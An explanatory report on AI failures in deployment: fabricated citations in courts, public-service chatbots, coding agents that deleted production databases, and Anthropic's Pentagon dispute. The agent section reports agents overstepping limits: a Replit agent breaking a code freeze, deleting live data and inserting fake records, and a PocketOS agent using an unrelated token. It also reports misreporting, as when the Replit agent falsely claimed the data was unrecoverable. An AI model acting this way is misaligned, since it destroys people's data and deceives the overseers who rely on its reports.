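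Two federal judges issued rulings containing errors after their staff used AI. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misstated case law. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, despite an unwritten ban in the judge's office (Neals, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes a July 20 order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi that named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and cited evidence that was not in the record. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file (Wingate, 2025).

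Both judges withdrew the documents after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Both said that someone had published an early draft before it went through several levels of review. If so, the failure was partly in document handling, and the normal review might have caught the errors. But accidentally releasing a draft full of invented material is far more dangerous than releasing one that is merely unfinished, because the invented draft looks finished. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned the judges, worried that the truth might never have emerged if the parties had been too poor to hire good lawyers.

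Lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, were caught citing fake cases. Their corrected brief contained more fake cases, as Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations*, a page of the news site Techdirt, on June 30, 2026. This could happen if, for example, lawyers replace each bad citation without opening the new source. Similarly, when the court in *Mata* questioned the lawyers' cases, they submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. Asking the same tool to confirm its own answer adds very little evidence that the answer is right.

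Every lawyer in these cases had a professional duty to check citations. That duty determines who is to blame for a false citation, but it does not ensure that anyone opens the source. Howe's entire career was at stake, and the six hours he spent on his draft would have allowed ten minutes for each of 36 authorities. He appears to have worked on improving the draft rather than verifying its claims. He may have been more confident in the tool because it came from a company whose database lawyers have trusted for decades. The Sixth Circuit warned that lawyers have a duty to understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal provider.

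Training has not reliably solved the problem either. In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi dealt with lawyers who had misused AI despite attending training, and identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing it (Charlotin).

### What courts and firms changed

The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree lawyers must verify AI output but disagree about how harshly to punish those who don't. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The Mississippi court disqualified the lawyers and ordered an audit of all their past filings. An audit is more useful than a fine for finding unnoticed errors. Sullivan & Cromwell voluntarily did a smaller one, rechecking its other filings in the Prince case.

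Many of the new rules require whoever signs a filing to vouch for it. Judge Cronan in New York now makes lawyers disclose AI use and certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify authorities, according to Demir. These rules make it harder to plead ignorance. But lawyers who sign federal filings already vouch for their legal basis, so another certification will help only if it prompts someone to check the filing.

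Judge Neals turned his unwritten ban on AI research and drafting into a written policy and strengthened his review process. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case, but they would not have caught the errors in his withdrawn order. Those errors mostly concerned the parties, the evidence and a statute, and to catch similar ones he depends on the second clerk comparing the draft with the case file.

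The Sixth Circuit's order to Howe went further than Wingate's rule by requiring him to produce a copy of every authority and explain any discrepancy between it and his brief. Making that comparison before filing would have exposed the false quotations and the reversed holding.

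## Chatbots that advise the public on government rules

A café owner who asks a city chatbot about staff tips usually lacks a lawyer's training to check the answer, and may act on it the same day. New York City, the British government and Alaska's courts have all offered the public such chatbots. New York launched early, and kept its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists found it recommending illegal acts. Britain expanded access gradually over two and a half years. Alaska's courts spent more than a year on a project planned for three months, then launched a chatbot with a narrower scope than they had intended.

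### Why questions about rules are hard

Rules change, but old versions stay in a model's training data. Retrieval helps if the stored pages are current. Each newly published or updated page is added to the British chatbot's search index, according to the official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). But the team behind the chatbot has warned other departments that its answers can only be as good as the pages they publish.

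The right answer also tends to depend on facts the user hasn't given. One question the British government suggests for its chatbot is "What free childcare am I entitled to?" The answer depends on the child's age, the parents' work and income, and which part of the country they live in. Parents may not know which of these facts matter, so a chatbot that doesn't ask for them can give a reply that is right for most families but wrong for theirs.

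Finally, users can't easily check the answer because they don't know the rule they are asking about. The VA clinicians who drafted notes with chatbots had at least seen the patient. With a public chatbot, no official reads the answer before the user does. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT's record describes how users can see the source pages and are encouraged to check them, which leaves the review to the users themselves.

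### New York's permanent beta test

Mayor Eric Adams's administration released the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help New York business owners look up city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

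Testing the chatbot on the twenty questions that business owners ask most often would probably have exposed several of the errors before launch.

Adams promised to find and fix the problems while the chatbot stayed online. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The city improved some answers, added warnings and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. Readers who tried it after the first report kept getting bad answers. Correcting the answers that journalists publish does little to fix the ones nobody has tested. The British team ruled out fixes aimed at specific questions for a similar reason. Its chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages, so an improvement has to work across all of them (Government Digital Service's *Developing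 GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

The city finally ended the project because of a budget gap. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it was unclear. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the news reports about the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. By February 4 the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

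The half-million-dollar saving was about 0.004% of the $12 billion gap Mamdani was trying to close, and he acknowledged that it would not be enough. The errors had been public since 2024, but they led to the shutdown only when someone needed an example of waste. If the city had treated it as a real test, it would have decided in advance which results would end the beta.

The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the whole programme poorly and had spent $100 million on it. Mamdani's government had nonetheless begun to embrace AI by July 2026, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

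### GOV.UK Chat and staged release

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built its first prototype in July 2023. GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval to answer from published guidance, with links to the pages it used. GDS widened access in stages:

| Stage | Users | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | A dozen testers, then 1,000 invited users | GPT-3.5 | Not accurate enough for GOV.UK |
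| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 people, recruited through business pages | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Some answerable questions got no answer |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 iPhone users | Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% accuracy and 88% answer rate, as reported in March 2026 |
| App release, from March 2026 | Anyone with the app who opts in | Claude | Performance level with the pilot, according to GDS |

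Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) gives two reasons why GDS held back after the first stage. First, answers were not accurate enough for the site and included a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Second, some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Such trust makes a wrong answer on a government website more dangerous than the same answer on an unknown site.

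For the 2024 pilot, specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored the answers' accuracy, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) compared them with reference answers written by its own content designers (Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024)). The trial left out HMRC's own manuals, which limited its use for complex tax questions, according to ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024). GDS also used a language model to evaluate answers automatically. Its metrics included factual precision, roughly the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. Tracking both helps a team distinguish hallucination, which lowers precision, from omission, which lowers recall.

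*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. These headline scores combine expert and automated assessment, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. Not all of the remaining 10% were false, since many of the failures answered part of the question correctly and left out the rest. However, the report gives no separate figure for false statements, which users would most want to know.

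The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of such questions get a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9% get a faulty or incomplete one and 12% get none. Users who get no answer can try the website or a helpline, but those who get a faulty or incomplete one are the bigger worry because they may think they have finished.

By the app pilot, the chatbot's accuracy score had risen 14 points from its earliest benchmark, but user survey results were similar to those from 2023. In 2023, nearly 70% of users found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied, compared with 73% and 64% in the pilot. The pilot survey had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Still, users who can't tell whether an answer is right can hardly rate its accuracy, so a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that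 a chatbot is ready.

Staged release has two main advantages over a single test before launch. Few people encounter the early errors, and the questions come from real users. In the web pilot, GDS found that people phrased some questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. A test set written by the team might never have included those phrasings. GDS then enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question, which also partly addresses the problem of missing facts.

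But each stage's results apply mainly to its own users. GDS changed the audience, the interface and the model between the two pilots, so the results from business users of GPT-4o did not show how well Claude would answer app users' questions about benefits. GDS in effect ran another test when it opened access without publicity on March 26 and monitored use before the official launch on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits (Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026)). At 90% accuracy, as many as 1,500 of the answers may have fallen short in some way.

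GDS said it went ahead because accuracy had improved, users reported that the chatbot saved them time, and its safeguards had blocked all 508 attempts in the pilots to trick it into harmful answers. GDS had also chosen slower models to improve accuracy, and answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. Its announcement doesn't give a minimum accuracy set in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether GDS would also have gone ahead at 85%.

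The app had 563,000 registered users at the May launch (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so a much larger group could now opt in. In August, GDS still called the chatbot experimental. It planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the website later in 2026 and was exploring versions that would carry out transactions for users. The 90% score doesn't measure how reliably the chatbot would submit a form, so transactions would need their own pilots.

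### Alaska's search for 100% accuracy

Probate is the court process for passing on a dead person's property, and many people go through it without a lawyer. The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot that could help them the way its family law helpline staff help callers. The project, called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), was meant to take three months. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported that AVA was already in its "final testing phase" in February 2025, but the court did not release it until January 2026.

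Hallucination was one cause of the delay. The team told AVA to use only the court's own material, but every model they tried sometimes went beyond it. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school (NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026)). That answer would waste an hour of a grieving user's time, but an invented deadline or the wrong form could do a family far more harm.

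Checking AVA's answers was the other cause. The team wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Staff asked AVA each one, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity. The developer, LawDroid, then refined the answers. Repeating this took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader (2026). They kept some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones they expected people to ask often.

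That selection is sensible for checking whether a new model has broken something, which matters because suppliers keep replacing the models AVA runs on. The result is much weaker evidence that AVA is accurate, since a perfect score on 16 questions is consistent with an error rate of about one in six. LawDroid had also refined AVA against questions from the same list, so the score probably overstates its accuracy.

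The main constraint was people's time, not computing. Under one set-up, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so AVA could answer all 91 questions for roughly 50 cents, but someone with legal knowledge had to read the answers. Runyon advises courts to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for content and checking, and 30% of another's for technical work.

Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said AVA needed to be "100% accurate". She was happy to release a basic version of other technology and improve it later, but people could be harmed by acting on a wrong answer from AVA. No chatbot could literally meet her standard, and probably no helpline could either. The developers of Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, reported 99% accuracy.

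The court lowered its ambitions for the tool. Marz said the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could do what its human facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The released version explains probate procedures and points users to forms and web pages. It does not tell users what to do in their case, review their documents or cover other areas of law, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. A court can therefore narrow the approved use to what its evidence covers, instead of delaying the launch. The court also keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit them and publish the results. An audit of real conversations would be far better evidence than the 16 questions.

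### Disclaimers and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

All three services warned users about mistakes. The best evidence on whether such warnings work comes from the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Neither a short notice on the start page nor a separate warning page before the chat was effective. Some users believed that only their own badly worded questions could cause errors. Others thought the answers had to be right because they came from GOV.UK, or assumed they would spot any mistake.

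GDS then moved the warnings into the chat itself. Timed messages explained hallucination, and users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than before, though GDS had also changed how it asked the question. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes a shorter introduction for the app, so the 80% figure may not apply to app users.

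Users who understand the risk must still check the answer against its source. Suppose 100 people get a wrong answer and 80 of them know that errors are possible. If half of those 80 open the source page, and three-quarters of those who open it notice that it contradicts the answer, only 30 of the 100 are protected. The 80% figure comes from research and the other two are assumptions, but they would have to be implausibly high for users to catch most errors after a warning. A link to the source is better than a warning alone because it gives users a way to check. It helps less with omissions, since an exception missing from the answer may be on a page the chatbot never retrieved.

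In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the discount retroactively. Moffatt did not read the page, according to the law firm Lerners. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

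In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

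The ruling undermines the idea that linking to the right page is enough to protect an organisation. It does not settle what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have. Air Canada may have had helpful terms in its contract, but it never produced them, so the tribunal found that it had not proven a contractual defence. The ruling was also made in a small-claims case. In an email discussion with Daly and other lawyers, Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. The case concerned an airline, and a public body might face different rules on liability.

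New York officials knew about the case. Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, said on a panel, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024)). Yet the city's main protection became a notice telling users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. The city had built the chatbot to explain the law to businesses, so people who followed the notice would have had little use for the tool.

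The notice also could not protect everyone affected. If an employer follows the chatbot's advice and takes a share of a waiter's tips, the waiter loses that money without having seen the notice.

### The case for launching an imperfect tool

Delaying these chatbots can also leave people without help. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. In a survey that Runyon cites, only one in four respondents agreed that US courts do enough for people without a lawyer. A widow who gives up on probate because she can't find the form has also been failed, but there is no chatbot transcript for journalists to report on.

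Withholding an official chatbot doesn't stop people from using AI. Figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, suggest that 54% of adults use AI tools. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. If so, some people without access to it will get worse answers elsewhere.

Suppose that, of 100 people with a question, 60 now find the right answer, 10 find a wrong one and 30 give up. With a chatbot, 80 get the right answer, 15 get a wrong one and 5 give up. The chatbot helps 20 more people and misleads 5 more, so it is worth launching if a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for a question about how to find an apprenticeship, but much less likely for a question about whether a landlord may turn someone away.

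To make this argument for a real chatbot, an agency needs to know what its users would otherwise do and how well that would work. The existing evidence is mixed. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat was faster and easier than browsing the website but only comparable to using its search box. Users found it a better starting point for exploring a topic because it can combine several pages. For people who already search successfully, the gain may be too small to justify many new errors. The case is stronger for people who would otherwise phone or give up.

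An agency could put the same questions to the chatbot, the helpline and people using the search box, and have experts grade all the answers without knowing where they came from. That would replace Marz's 100% with an achievable standard, but it would not measure what people do with the answers. With a waiting list like the one for GDS's 2024 pilot, an agency could measure that at little expense by admitting people at random and comparing how many in the admitted and waiting groups claimed what they were owed, filed the right form or still had to call.

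## AI agents with access to company production systems

GOV.UK Chat can tell people about a government form but cannot submit it for them. Software companies already use agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take actions. An agent can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. Many agents write and test code, and some can also change production systems, which are the live databases and services that a company's customers use.

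A chatbot that wrongly concludes a customer database is empty would tell the user, who could check the database and correct the mistake. An agent that makes the same error may run a command that makes sense only for an empty database, such as one that rebuilds its tables, and delete the customers' records before anyone reads its output. Unlike most chatbots, an agent can count the records first, but it may not do so unless the software around it forces the check.

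### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin tried to build an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he had a prototype within hours, and by July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

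heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin had told the agent, in a file of standing instructions, to make no changes without explicit permission and to show him every proposed change first. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted his live database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

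When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had run a command called "db:push" because the database "appeared empty". Commands with that name usually change a database's tables to match definitions in the code and can delete tables in the process, so the explanation is plausible. But a model's account of its own actions is generated text like any other and may be wrong, and the agent also said it had "panicked". Either an earlier command had already emptied the database, or the agent mistook a full database for an empty one and then destroyed it.

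The agent also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, although Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to, and it falsely reported that almost all systems were working. Gizmodo places the invented people several days before the deletion, although some coverage treats the fake data as an attempt to hide it. Developers often use made-up records for testing, but such records are much more of a problem when an app uses the same database for testing and for live customers, as Replit's apps did at the time.

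The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, saying it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so the agent could have corrected its answer by checking the guide. The false claim was potentially the agent's most harmful error, since a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data. The app was only a demo, though it held real data, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

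Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risking live code, according to Fortune (2025). The planning mode addressed a problem that Lemkin ran into again on July 20, when he declared another freeze and the agent broke it within seconds. His freeze was an instruction in the model's input, and models sometimes fail to follow instructions. A mode that gives the agent no way to change anything protects live code even when that happens.

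Even with separate development and production databases, an agent that deletes a table can still affect live customers. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, but publishing the app applies any changes in that database's structure, including deleted tables, to the production database. A person now has to publish the app before the deletion takes effect there.

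### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but nobody did.

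Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

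The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which employees linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier outage affected an internal system, but the later statement gives readers the impression that nothing happened.

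### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. For the deletion, it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had thought the token could only be used to manage web domains.

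In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the post-mortem from Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway issues. Railway also offered a token limited to one project and environment, but it concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent sent its command to an older API that deleted the volume immediately.

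Railway's website then showed the backups as unavailable, and Crane reported that his latest usable copy was three months old. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data, as Crane announced on April 27 in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Like Lemkin, he had at first received false information about recovery, though from an ordinary web page rather than a model. His customers still had an outage of about 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Rental businesses had to reconstruct their bookings from payments, calendars and emails, Particle News reported.

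Railway now also delays deletions through the older interface and deletions of backups by 48 hours. It plans to make the scope of each token clearer.

### How the agents reached live systems

Increased autonomy is a form of use-case drift that is easy to miss, because the request can stay the same. An engineer who types "fix this bug" may at first get a suggestion to copy into the code. Later the agent may run the fix in a test environment, and eventually change the live system. A bad suggestion typically wastes a few minutes and a broken test system perhaps an afternoon, but a mistake on a live system can cause a company to lose its customers' data.

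Replit used one database for both testing and live use. The agent therefore gained access to live data as soon as Lemkin put real records into his project, without anyone having to decide to allow it. About a week after his first prototype, he was relying on the agent not to touch a system it had full power to change. He grew more cautious and wrote stricter instructions, but he could not test whether the agent would obey them.

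Amazon's engineers had previously used Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helped them write code. Kiro, launched in July 2025, could act on its own, and within five months engineers were letting it work on a live service. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely. A developer who asks AI for help with a function raises such a figure as much as one who lets it repair a live system.

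At PocketOS, the agent moved from staging to production within a single task, without anyone deciding to extend its use. The token's role drifted more slowly. Crane had created it for one job, but it stayed on disk with permission to do every other job in the account.

The published accounts of the three incidents do not describe any new assessment between the agent's first use and the damage. Replit, Amazon and Railway all changed their safeguards afterwards.

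Limiting an agent to suggestions is safer, but people can still act on bad ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said AI tools were involved in only one of the incidents it had reviewed, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of them involved AI-written code. The problem resembles that of the benefits office's out-of-date leaflet, except that the engineer could change a system used by millions.

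### Permissions or the model?

Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. This argument has considerable merit. AWS's far larger outage of October 2025 began with a timing fault in software that manages internet addresses automatically, and *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) warns that blaming language models for every outage hides the specific mechanisms behind it. An access token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion however badly the model reasoned. A company can also change an agent's access in an afternoon, but it can't retrain Claude.

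But permissions that are safe for one user can be unsafe for another. Companies give engineers broad access partly because they expect them to hesitate before deleting a live service, and to ask a colleague if they're unsure. Nobody had established that Kiro would do the same. The PocketOS case is even harder to explain by permissions alone. A person asked to fix a problem in staging would seldom take a token from an unrelated file and use it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab accepts that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that agents often have a wrong model of how production differs from staging.

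Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but Amazon did not compare how many serious errors agents and engineers make per thousand changes, which it would need to do to show this. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about access.

The two explanations don't really compete, because a lasting loss needs several things to go wrong together:

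chance of lasting loss = chance of a destructive command × chance that access allows it × chance that nobody can undo it

Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one task in 1,000, its access permits half of these commands, and one in five of the resulting deletions is permanent. The company then permanently loses data in one task in 10,000. A model that issues half as many destructive commands halves this risk, as does an access token that permits half as many of them. The company can eliminate the risk by withholding all access to live systems, but then the agent can't do the live work the company wanted it for.

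### What the safeguards prevent

Limits on access work best when the agent doesn't need the access. The PocketOS agent didn't need to reach production, so a token restricted to staging would not have interfered with its work. Kiro's access is harder to limit, because an agent that repairs a live service has to be able to change it. Amazon could have withheld permission to delete, but an agent can also break a service with a bad setting.

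Keeping test and live environments separate stops a test command from reaching live data, if the agent has no credentials for the live environment. A successful test doesn't prove that a change is safe, because the test database may be much smaller than the real one and lack its odd old records.

A delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, and Railway's 48 hours would probably have been plenty for PocketOS, whose service went down at once. The delay is less useful if an agent deletes records that nobody looks at until the end of the month. It doesn't help if an agent overwrites correct prices with wrong ones, because nothing is deleted. Backups help in that case, but a company that makes them once a day can lose up to a day's bookings. A company also can't roll back a payment to a stranger or an email to 10,000 customers.

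Approval by a second person would very likely have stopped a plan to delete and recreate a live environment. Approval works less well if the agent asks for it 200 times a day, because reviewers get used to clicking yes. One response is to have other software do some of the checking. In PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), frontier models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. PostgresAI, which sells database tools, then tried a design in which one model drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy, another model reviews it, and only an ordinary program with fixed rules can write to the live database. This design blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes, which is promising, but the reviewing model failed to catch the thirteenth.

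### Newer agents and longer tasks

At the time of Lemkin's experiment in mid-2025, agents often failed at software tasks that would take a skilled person more than an hour or two. Current agents often finish tasks that would take a day or more, though their success still varies widely between kinds of work. The Replit case is therefore poor evidence of how often a current agent would ignore a code freeze, but it is better evidence about the set-up, which would have put live data within reach of any agent, however reliable.

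Serious mistakes still happen, though. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

Companies also give better agents more work. Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions a week in 2025 and one in 10,000 was destructive. The company would have an accident every ten weeks on average. If the successor's actions are a tenth as likely to be destructive but it takes 20,000 a week, the company will have an accident every five weeks. The newer agent is better and may well be worth its accidents, but the company still needs the safeguards.

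Some engineers now want AI agents to respond first when a live system fails. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea. Tane wants agents to investigate failures, fix what they can, and wake a person only for problems they can't solve, and he thinks they can already do most of this work. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and predicts "wild" AI-related reliability incidents.

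In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation when looking for the source of a failure. An agent that makes this mistake would send engineers to the wrong service if it can only read the logs. If it can also make changes, it may restart or delete a service that was working.

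## The dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons

Replit, Amazon and Railway tightened their safeguards after an agent had done damage, whereas Anthropic objected in advance to two military uses of its model Claude. It said that Claude was not ready for weapons that kill without human control, and its contracts barred the US military from using the model for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, replied that a supplier has no say over lawful military operations, and it labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that label, one in favour of Anthropic and the other in favour of the Pentagon. Much of the evidence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin.

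### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

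Anthropic's usage policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so it in effect defines which uses the company approves. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each one, and the monitoring software cannot block anything.

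### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so the demand applied to other companies too.

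Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower. It covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). On the morning of March 4, the Pentagon's negotiator,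 Under Secretary Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. It challenged each in a separate court.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
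| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Did the law allow the designation? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

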